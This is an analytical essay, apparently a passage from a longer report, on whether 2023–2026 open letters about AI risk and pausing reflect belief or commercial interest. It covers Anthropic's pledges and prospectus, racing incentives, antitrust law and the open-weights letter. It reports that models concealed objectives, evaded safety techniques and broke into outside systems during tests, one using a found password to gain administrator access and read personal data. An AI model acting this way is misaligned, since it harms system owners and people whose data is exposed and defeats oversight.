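Musk registered an AI company in Nevada 13 days before the date on the letter, but journalists didn't report the filing until April. People who read the letter in March did not know that Musk, its most famous signatory, was entering the AI business.

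The pause also would not have delayed xAI. The first Grok was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests, so Musk could have trained it during the pause while OpenAI waited.

However, Musk had been giving the same warning for years without a lab of his own to protect. In 2014 he compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and the next year he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI. Most likely, he believed the warning and also stood to gain from the pause.

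His belief has had little visible effect on how xAI behaves. In its 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This reveals little about the other signatories, who didn't know about the Nevada company either.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

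In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this promise, along with similar ones OpenAI and Meta made in 2025, in an August 2026 letter reproduced in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. By then Anthropic had dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, in a February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

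Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time that nobody would benefit if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic might still delay a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

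Seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger levels, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still came first in the index, with a C+. Axios notes that the panel was hardly neutral, since it included Stuart Russell, who helped draft the pause letter. But the old promises are public, so anyone can check the finding by comparing them with the new ones.

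For more than two years, the 2023 promise probably helped Anthropic recruit worried researchers and reassure customers, and it demanded very little of the company while the models were weak. Anthropic dropped it about six weeks before revealing Mythos, a model that could find security flaws people had missed for nearly two decades. The old policy might not have required a pause for Mythos. Even so, outsiders can put little weight on a promise that a company can withdraw as it starts to matter, whether or not the company meant it.

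### The June proposal and the share offering

On 4 June 2026, at the end of an essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. If it could check on competitors, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as they did too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes this as a market leader saying it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products.

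Three days earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had confidentially sent the US stock market regulator a draft of its share prospectus. That timing is the main support for the charge that the essay was cover for the offering. The essay could have helped the offering by making the company look responsible again after February and by letting future shareholders know that Anthropic might soon have AI that builds its own successor.

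The charge is plausible, because the pledge required nothing until someone invented a way to verify a pause, and "We expect that we would" is weaker than "we will". But securities law limits publicity before an offering, and saying publicly that you may halt your main product is an odd way to promote a company. Anthropic had also already said in February, before the draft filing, that it would not stop alone.

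Anthropic's statements to investors are a better test, and they match what it says elsewhere, at least about stopping alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the full prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. So the company intends to pursue recursive self-improvement as fast as it can, while wanting the power to slow it. This is consistent if Anthropic really can't affect the race by stopping, but it is also very convenient for its business.

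Amodei went further on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, publishing an essay that asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already objected. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own, which is understandable for anyone selling AI to customers who need it to be safe, such as banks.

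Some people who want a slowdown don't trust Anthropic to lead it. Steven Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, one of the two nonprofits behind *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), he says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to get AI companies to compete on safety. The MisAnthropic Statement made a similar attack. Adler's criticism is some evidence against the view that the July letter was meant to serve Anthropic.

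### Warnings that investors can sue over

In its S-1 prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Unlike an open letter, an S-1 has legal consequences. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the document misstates or omits something that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. The company is liable even for honest mistakes, but its directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The newsletter The State of AI argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, and that the filing would change this.

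The warnings in Anthropic's filing are more specific than those in any of the letters. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure. It also warned that a misaligned model could undermine its safety research, which models increasingly do, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The company disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

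Companies fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves, so a reader can't take all this as a confession. They face more legal risk from leaving out a danger than from exaggerating one. If the share price falls, shareholders may claim that the company hid a danger, and a company that listed it has a good defence. Hardly anyone sues over exaggerated warnings, since a buyer who believed one would have paid less for the shares or not bought any.

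Anthropic's lawyers also had little choice but to warn of extinction in the filing. Amodei, the company's chief executive, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Whether or not he meant it, an unhappy shareholder could have quoted him in court if the company had left the warning out.

Standard legal protection doesn't fully explain these warnings, though. Every company that lists its shares has the same incentive to mention remote dangers, yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first in modern times to go this far. The length of the section matters less than people have suggested. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, but Quantinuum, a computing company not known for predicting catastrophe, used 50,400. The details about the four models are more useful because they are factual claims that investors could check and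 sue over.

The filing is especially hard to reconcile with the hype theory. If frightening people sold shares, Anthropic should have put its most frightening warnings in the document it used to sell them. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Evan Hubinger had been much blunter in September about the lack of a plan for superintelligence. The filing's warnings were mild by the standards of Anthropic's own staff, though still extreme for Wall Street. Management seems to have thought that stronger warnings would put buyers off.

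Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. The same is true of any prospectus, because its purpose is to inform investors, so nobody should treat the filing as Anthropic's full opinion of the danger.

### The political price of speaking out

Anthropic also told investors that its statements on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas. The company said it expected to continue its advocacy and its support for political groups anyway.

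President Trump said in February that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliation, but a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September.

If Anthropic's warnings were a strategy to win friendly regulation, the company kept to it even though it was going badly. This is the filing's best evidence against a purely strategic reading, because a business that doesn't believe its warnings should drop them when they start to cost more than they earn.

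This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's worst trouble came from the dispute over military use of its models, and only partly from anything it said about extinction. Companies also list political risks in a prospectus to protect themselves, as they do with other risks. And a company can't easily drop a position that its customers and employees associate with it, even if that position now hurts the company. Anthropic may have calculated that staying on good terms with worried researchers was worth a quarrel with the White House.

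### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, the former Microsoft executive who said this about the labs in July, also mocked the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* with the line "Please government, stop the very work I am doing." The AI Daily Brief found that this was the most common complaint about the letter. In September David Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative news site.

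The objection is that executives who think their work may be catastrophic could stop it today. Since they carry on, the argument goes, they either don't believe the warning or care more about winning, and either way readers should be less willing to take their advice.

The labs answer that it wouldn't help for one of them to stop alone. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", but would not give the world the wider deliberation it needs. It might even make things worse by letting the least cautious developers catch up.

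A small model shows when this answer works. Suppose there are n labs, and each gains g by racing. Each lab that races also adds to the danger, and the extra danger costs every lab d. A lab that thinks only of itself will race if g is greater than d. But all the labs would be better off if they all stopped, as long as g is less than n times d. They are therefore stuck in a prisoner's dilemma when

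d < g < nd

With four labs, let g = 10 be what a lab gains by racing and d = 4 the harm each racing lab does to every lab, including itself. A lab is then 10 − 4 = 6 better off if it races, whatever the others do. But if all four race, each ends up with 10 − 16 = −6, and if all four stop, each gets 0, so they need an agreement, as the letter says.

If the danger grows to d = 12, racing costs a lab more than it gains, and stopping alone is the rational choice even if nobody follows. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, made this argument in August. Zvi quotes him as writing, "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". Irving thought the situation was already so dangerous that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier lab, and added that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. Zvi didn't yet agree but was much less sure than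 he had been two weeks earlier.

An executive who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more would seem to be in Irving's version of the game, since no profit is worth that much risk of their own death. They can still argue for racing by denying that stopping reduces the danger. If a careful lab stops and a careless one takes the lead, the careful lab's d may be zero or even negative, and it should keep racing.

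This could be true of one lab, but Felstead points out that each frontier lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors, and they can't all be right. A lab's judgement of its own carefulness is also the one that money is most likely to distort, so this step deserves more suspicion than the warning itself.

### The law against agreeing to stop

If the labs can't stop alone, they could agree to stop together, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but some kinds are so likely to be harmful that judges condemn them without hearing any justification. A promise between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause might be treated as one because the labs would be promising not to develop or sell new products.

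Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. In the 1970s an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that avoids a catastrophe, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

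The legal risk depends on how the labs pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the problem. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses three versions of the scheme:

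- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This is legally safe because nobody has agreed to anything.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still reduces another lab's output.
- The labs sign an agreement with each other. This is the riskiest, and the terms that would make it work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also be the evidence against them in court.

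A law that required the labs to stop at a specified danger level would remove most of the problem, because labs that stopped to obey it would not be conspiring. So the labs have a real reason to ask the government for help. Felstead opposes giving them a general exemption because it could become a cover for collusion.

### What is left of the objection

Competition law doesn't stop a lab from slowing down by itself. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At about that time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A partial pause of a few weeks is very different from what Sinofsky has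 in mind, but the company survived it. A lab can therefore slow down alone, though probably not for long without losing its lead.

Anthropic's executives can't blame pressure from shareholders for how fast the company moves either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against profit.

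Money is a more serious constraint. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, enough for a delay of some months, but has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so a long pause with falling sales could ruin the company. But Anthropic chose to sign those contracts, which made stopping much harder.

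The labs could also do more to prepare for a joint slowdown without waiting for the federal government. John Schulman, the first listed signatory of the July letter, wrote in a comment that he would like labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, even before the USG gets involved." In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outside verification. Its signatories did not see this as a substitute for laws, but they expected AI to move faster than governments.

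The labs could start with steps that carry little legal risk. They could let outsiders verify how much computing power they use for training, or publish the exact conditions under which each would stop. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. A lab that took these steps would have a much better answer to Sinofsky than one that had only signed a letter.

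## Letters from people with the opposite interests

If commercial interest explains who signs warnings about AI, it should also explain who signs letters with the opposite message. A good test came on 24 July 2026, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, when 25 companies and other organisations sent a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026).

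The signatories were worried about how the Trump administration might respond to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration was considering measures that included sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

### The open-weights letter

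Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text of the letter, much of which is about business. The signatories argue that open models let universities and start-ups use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and that customers who run their own models can't get locked into one supplier. They also argue that openness makes AI safer, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and because closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". In one such failure shortly before the letter, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, one of the signatories.

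They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

Only organisations signed this letter, and most have an obvious commercial reason to support it. The table groups the 25 signatories by their main business, though several belong in more than one row.

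| Business | Launch signatories | What they gain from open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | More customers who need their own hardware |
| Cloud services, software and AI applications | Microsoft, IBM, Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Cheaper models to rent out or build into products |
| Developing open models | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection | Freedom to release their own models |
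| Hosting or comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena | More models to host and compare |
| Investing in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the companies they own part of |
| Other | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla, Mariana Minerals | Varies, and for a mining company probably little beyond cheaper software |

The requests suit the people making them. Nvidia sells the computing power that they want more people to have. The letter doesn't mention chip sales to China, which Nvidia wants and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to stop.

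The signatures aren't independent either. Nvidia has invested in Hugging Face, Mistral, Perplexity and Reflection. GitHub and Red Hat signed later, after their owners, Microsoft and IBM.

The strategic reading fits this letter better than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories were mostly employees speaking for themselves. That doesn't make the argument about defenders wrong. The signatories also concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. These concessions deserve more trust than the sentences around them because they hurt the signatories' case.

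### OpenAI on both lists

The companies missing from the list of signatories on launch day were also consistent with commercial motives. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones.

This pattern lasted about a day. OpenAI soon added its name, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported, and Google joined the same weekend. Amazon also signed, although it is Anthropic's largest investor according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, including SpaceX, whose staff did not sign *Pacing the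 Frontier*.

On 28 July, a few days after signing a letter in defence of open models, OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Its defence of open models counts against the view that labs talk about danger in order to get rid of them.

A critic can find commercial reasons for OpenAI, Google and Amazon to sign a letter supporting open models. OpenAI and Google have both released some open models. Google also rents out computers on which customers run other people's open models, while OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia and has Microsoft as a major shareholder. Amazon's cloud business gives it a reason to sign that may outweigh its stake in Anthropic. These interests are real, but if OpenAI and Google had refused to sign, the same critic would have pointed to their closed models. A reader learns nothing from an explanation that would have fitted either choice.

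Signing both letters was also easy for OpenAI because neither obliges it to release a model or to slow one down. In June, the company had already called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, so its position on pacing predated the July letters.

Sam Altman knew how that position might look. He said in a podcast interview that the industry had to find a way to pace development that nobody would see as regulatory capture or as collusion between the labs. The remark appears in 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in Business Insider. Signing a letter in favour of open models is an easy way to answer the charge of capture, so the reputation account explains OpenAI's behaviour better than the capture account does.

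Both letters can also be read as sincere, because they don't contradict each other. A person can think that today's open models do more good than harm and also want a way to slow automated research at the frontier. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies on the open-weights list. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta made up 583 of its first 1,134 signatories, or 51%.

### Why Anthropic refused

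Anthropic was the only frontier lab that didn't sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left it alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also still depend on. Critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect that business.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hostile governments, because neither is likely to be an American business. He admitted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

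He agreed with much of the letter but objected to its safety claims that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave a counterexample from biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. He thought testing before release should settle the question, rather than a general principle for or against open weights.

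Amodei proposed three measures instead, and all of them would help Anthropic commercially:

- Keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China would hold back Chinese competitors.
- Cracking down on industrial-scale distillation would make it harder for them to copy what Anthropic's models can do.
- Mandatory safety tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but failing one could be worse for an open developer, who can't restrict access and monitor users as a closed lab can.

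Each measure also has a safety argument that doesn't depend on who makes it. Amodei had described the same two fears, of authoritarian governments with superior AI and of misuse by attackers, in an essay six months earlier, well before Kimi K3 threatened competitors' prices.

Amodei refused to sign this letter over a few claims, whereas Moshe Vardi signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line. The refusal brought Amodei several days of bad publicity shortly before a share offering. A company that cared mainly about its image would have signed, as OpenAI and Google did, since the letter required nothing of it. The refusal is therefore some evidence that Amodei believes what he says about open models. It isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic has more to lose from open models than its rivals do, with no advertising or cloud business to fall back on if customers switch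 to a free model.

### Two letters from 2023

Companies and researchers had signed letters against restrictions before. On 30 June 2023, more than 150 European executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault, Heineken and Airbus, signed a letter criticising the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. They argued that its rules for general-purpose models would bring heavy compliance costs and liability risks and drive innovative companies out of Europe.

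Most of these companies wanted to buy AI rather than sell it, so they stood to benefit if it was cheap and available. The organisers had a more direct stake, which readers who looked only at the famous industrial names would have missed. Cédric O, best known as France's former digital minister, advised Mistral, a French model developer founded that April, and owned shares in it. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg's investment firm had just invested in Mistral.

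On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI safety summit, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They included Yann LeCun of Meta, which was giving away its Llama models; Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face; and Andrew Ng, who invests in AI start-ups. Mozilla had promised $30 million that spring to a start-up for open-source AI.

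However, the statement also attracted academics and campaigners who had no model to sell and worried about a few companies controlling the technology. Like the warnings, it had support both from people who stood to profit and from people who acted on principle. That same month, Ng and LeCun had accused others of spreading fear for commercial reasons, and they could have been accused of commercial motives themselves with about as much justification.

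### The MisAnthropic Statement

By November 2026, some of the people worried about AI had turned against Anthropic, the company that talked most about safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long, accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using "safety branding" to win over investors and staff, "quietly" weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its signatories conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

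The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) played down its own part at first. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), announced that the nonprofit had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the CAIS newsletter that CAIS had led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. This is a minor matter of presentation, though slightly awkward in a campaign against branding.

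According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the coalition included AI safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists (who want AI built as fast as possible). Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, signed alongside Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

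People with opposite interests could sign the same letter because its wording was ambiguous. To an accelerationist, "self-serving regulation" can mean that Anthropic wants too many rules, to keep competitors out. CAIS itself accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, so the same phrase can also mean that Anthropic wants too few. A signature therefore doesn't show whether the signatory thinks Anthropic's warnings are true.

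Soares does think so, and published his own case the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argues that people who take it on themselves to build superintelligence because they can do it more safely than others also have a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that make this necessary. He complains that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. The closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

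That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. But he had an excellent opportunity to use fear to promote Anthropic, on national television two months before the share offering, and he didn't take it. Soares accuses him of acting as if the danger were smaller than he believes it is, which is close to the opposite of hype.

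Anthropic had already answered the main charges, in Jared Kaplan's interview with Time about the changed pledges and in Amodei's August post about regulation.

Some of these charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, since it published the new policy and Kaplan defended it in public. The charge about regulation is the weakest, because the California law Anthropic endorsed puts its heaviest duties on companies of Anthropic's size. Anthropic does contradict itself by warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. It doesn't deny doing either, so the dispute is over whether racing is justified.

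### Who stood to gain from attacking Anthropic

The statement's website listed 92 signatories on 18 November. The table sorts them by the affiliations they gave, and a few could easily go in another row.

| Group | Names | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business that competes with Anthropic or profits from alternatives to it | 5 | Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face), Igor Babuschkin (River AI, formerly xAI), Guillaume Verdon (Extropic, AI chips), George Hotz (the tiny corp, AI computers), Joseph Jacks (OSS Capital, open-source investments) |
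| Other company or fund connected with AI, with no clear gain | 5 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Geoff Ralston (Safe AI Fund) |
| Writers and copyright campaigners | 4 | Mary Rasenberger (the Authors Guild), the novelist Joanne Harris |
| Safety, technology and campaign groups | 27 | Nate Soares (MIRI), Holly Elmore (PauseAI US) |
| Academics and others with no evident business interest | 51 | Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, the mathematician Peter Scholze |

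About one in twenty signatories had a competing business, so commercial rivalry explains very few of the signatures. Nobody gave a current job at OpenAI, Google or Meta, the rivals with most to gain, perhaps because the website's introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as racing to build superintelligence too.

Signatories with no evident business interest may still have one. George Church, who signed as a Harvard geneticist, has co-founded many biotechnology companies. Writers have a separate dispute with Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Campaign groups compete for donations and attention, and attacking a much-discussed company just before its share offering is a good way to get attention.

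People with no stake can still be poorly informed. The list includes a dozen mathematicians, who probably know no more about Anthropic's lobbying than any other careful newspaper reader. But their signatures are evidence that distrust of the company's safety image extends well beyond its competitors. A critic who dismisses *Pacing the Frontier* because its signatories own shares can't consistently ignore this list, since hardly anyone on it appears to own any.

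### The groups that didn't sign

Hendrycks has also claimed that some AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but didn't sign it for fear of losing relationships or funding. He didn't name the groups, so outsiders can't ask them whether this is true. As the organiser, he has a reason to prefer this explanation for missing signatures to the obvious one, that people thought the statement was wrong or unfair.

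The fear is plausible. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their equity, and many of the company's employees were about to become rich. Some of that money will probably go to AI safety organisations, whose researchers may also want access to Anthropic's models or a job there. In this case, money may have kept some people from giving a warning, whereas critics usually suspect that it motivates warnings.

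If some groups stay silent to avoid upsetting donors, a missing name is weaker evidence of disagreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 50 safety groups agree with a statement and 30 don't. If all 20 sign, every missing group disagrees. If 10 of the 20 stay silent, 40 groups are missing and a quarter of them agree.

The pressure on signatories also differs from letter to letter. Someone who hoped for a grant or a job from Anthropic had no reason to avoid endorsing *Pacing the Frontier*, which the company supported, but had a good reason not to sign the November statement. Comparing the two lists of signatories would therefore make Anthropic look more popular among safety researchers than it is. On the other side, a start-up that depends on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud may have signed the open-weights letter partly to please a supplier, which would make the signatories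 look more enthusiastic than they are.

Fear of donors can't explain every absence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have signed several warnings, were not among the 92 signatories on 18 November, although the executive director of Russell's research centre was. The three may have disagreed, disliked attacking one company, or not yet replied. A confidential survey of safety organisations would test Hendrycks's claim better, because they could answer without upsetting their funders.

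## What the letters change in public opinion, markets and policy

An open letter can serve a commercial interest only if the public, investors or governments react to it. Researchers have run experiments to test whether warnings distract people from present harms, but the evidence about markets and policy is mostly indirect.

### Experiments on distraction

The best test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the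 New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed participants' average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

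| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 in the US) | Study 2 (1,500 each in the US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 in the US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
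| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harm, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was +0.11. Judging by its P value, that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall of 0.42 is very unlikely there.

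But the two studies aren't perfectly comparable. Study 2 included British participants, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. A small distraction effect could therefore still exist under some conditions. Study 3 was partly meant to replicate the earlier two, but no independent team seems to have repeated the experiments.

A bigger limitation is that participants could rate every danger highly at once, while parliamentary time and newspaper front pages are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas. The *Stochastic Parrots* criticism was at least partly about agendas, so the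 experiments address only some of it.

### How well the warnings persuade

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute agreed with the wording of the Statement on AI Risk, which had come out about two months earlier. This doesn't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because no poll had tested the wording before the statement came out, and many people will agree that preventing extinction should be a priority if a pollster asks them.

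People can also agree with a sentence without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is closer to everyday life, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. Their organisations want the public to be more involved in AI policy, so they have a good reason to find out which messages work.

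In August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious (2026) held focus groups on how to talk about catastrophic risk. Its researchers expected to be able to build on people's present worries about AI, but found that they also needed a real example of harm to make catastrophe seem plausible. The story of the Hugging Face break-in made a clear difference. It also reminded participants of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the script's mention of Hollywood may have prompted this. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but these suggest that OpenAI's accident may have done more to make the danger believable than an open letter could.

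This counts against the strategic accounts, because a letter would be a fairly weak way for a lab to frighten the public. But most letters are aimed at politicians and journalists, who may react differently.

### Whether the messenger matters

It isn't clear how people react to a warning from an AI company. They may discount it because the company has something to sell, or find it more convincing because companies don't usually say that their own product could kill everyone.

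The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed US adults about whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. Others trusted sources such as AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. People who knew little about current AI were more likely to rely on the companies that make it. The institute organised the pause letter and is a nonprofit, so the result suits it. More importantly, the questions were about trust in general, and someone who distrusts a company's reassurances might still believe its warnings.

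An experiment by Meijuan Zhang comes close to separating the effect of a warning about AI from the effect of who gives it. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock Weibo post that described a risk from AI and was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post. Zhang (2026) has published the responses in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, but not an analysis of them.

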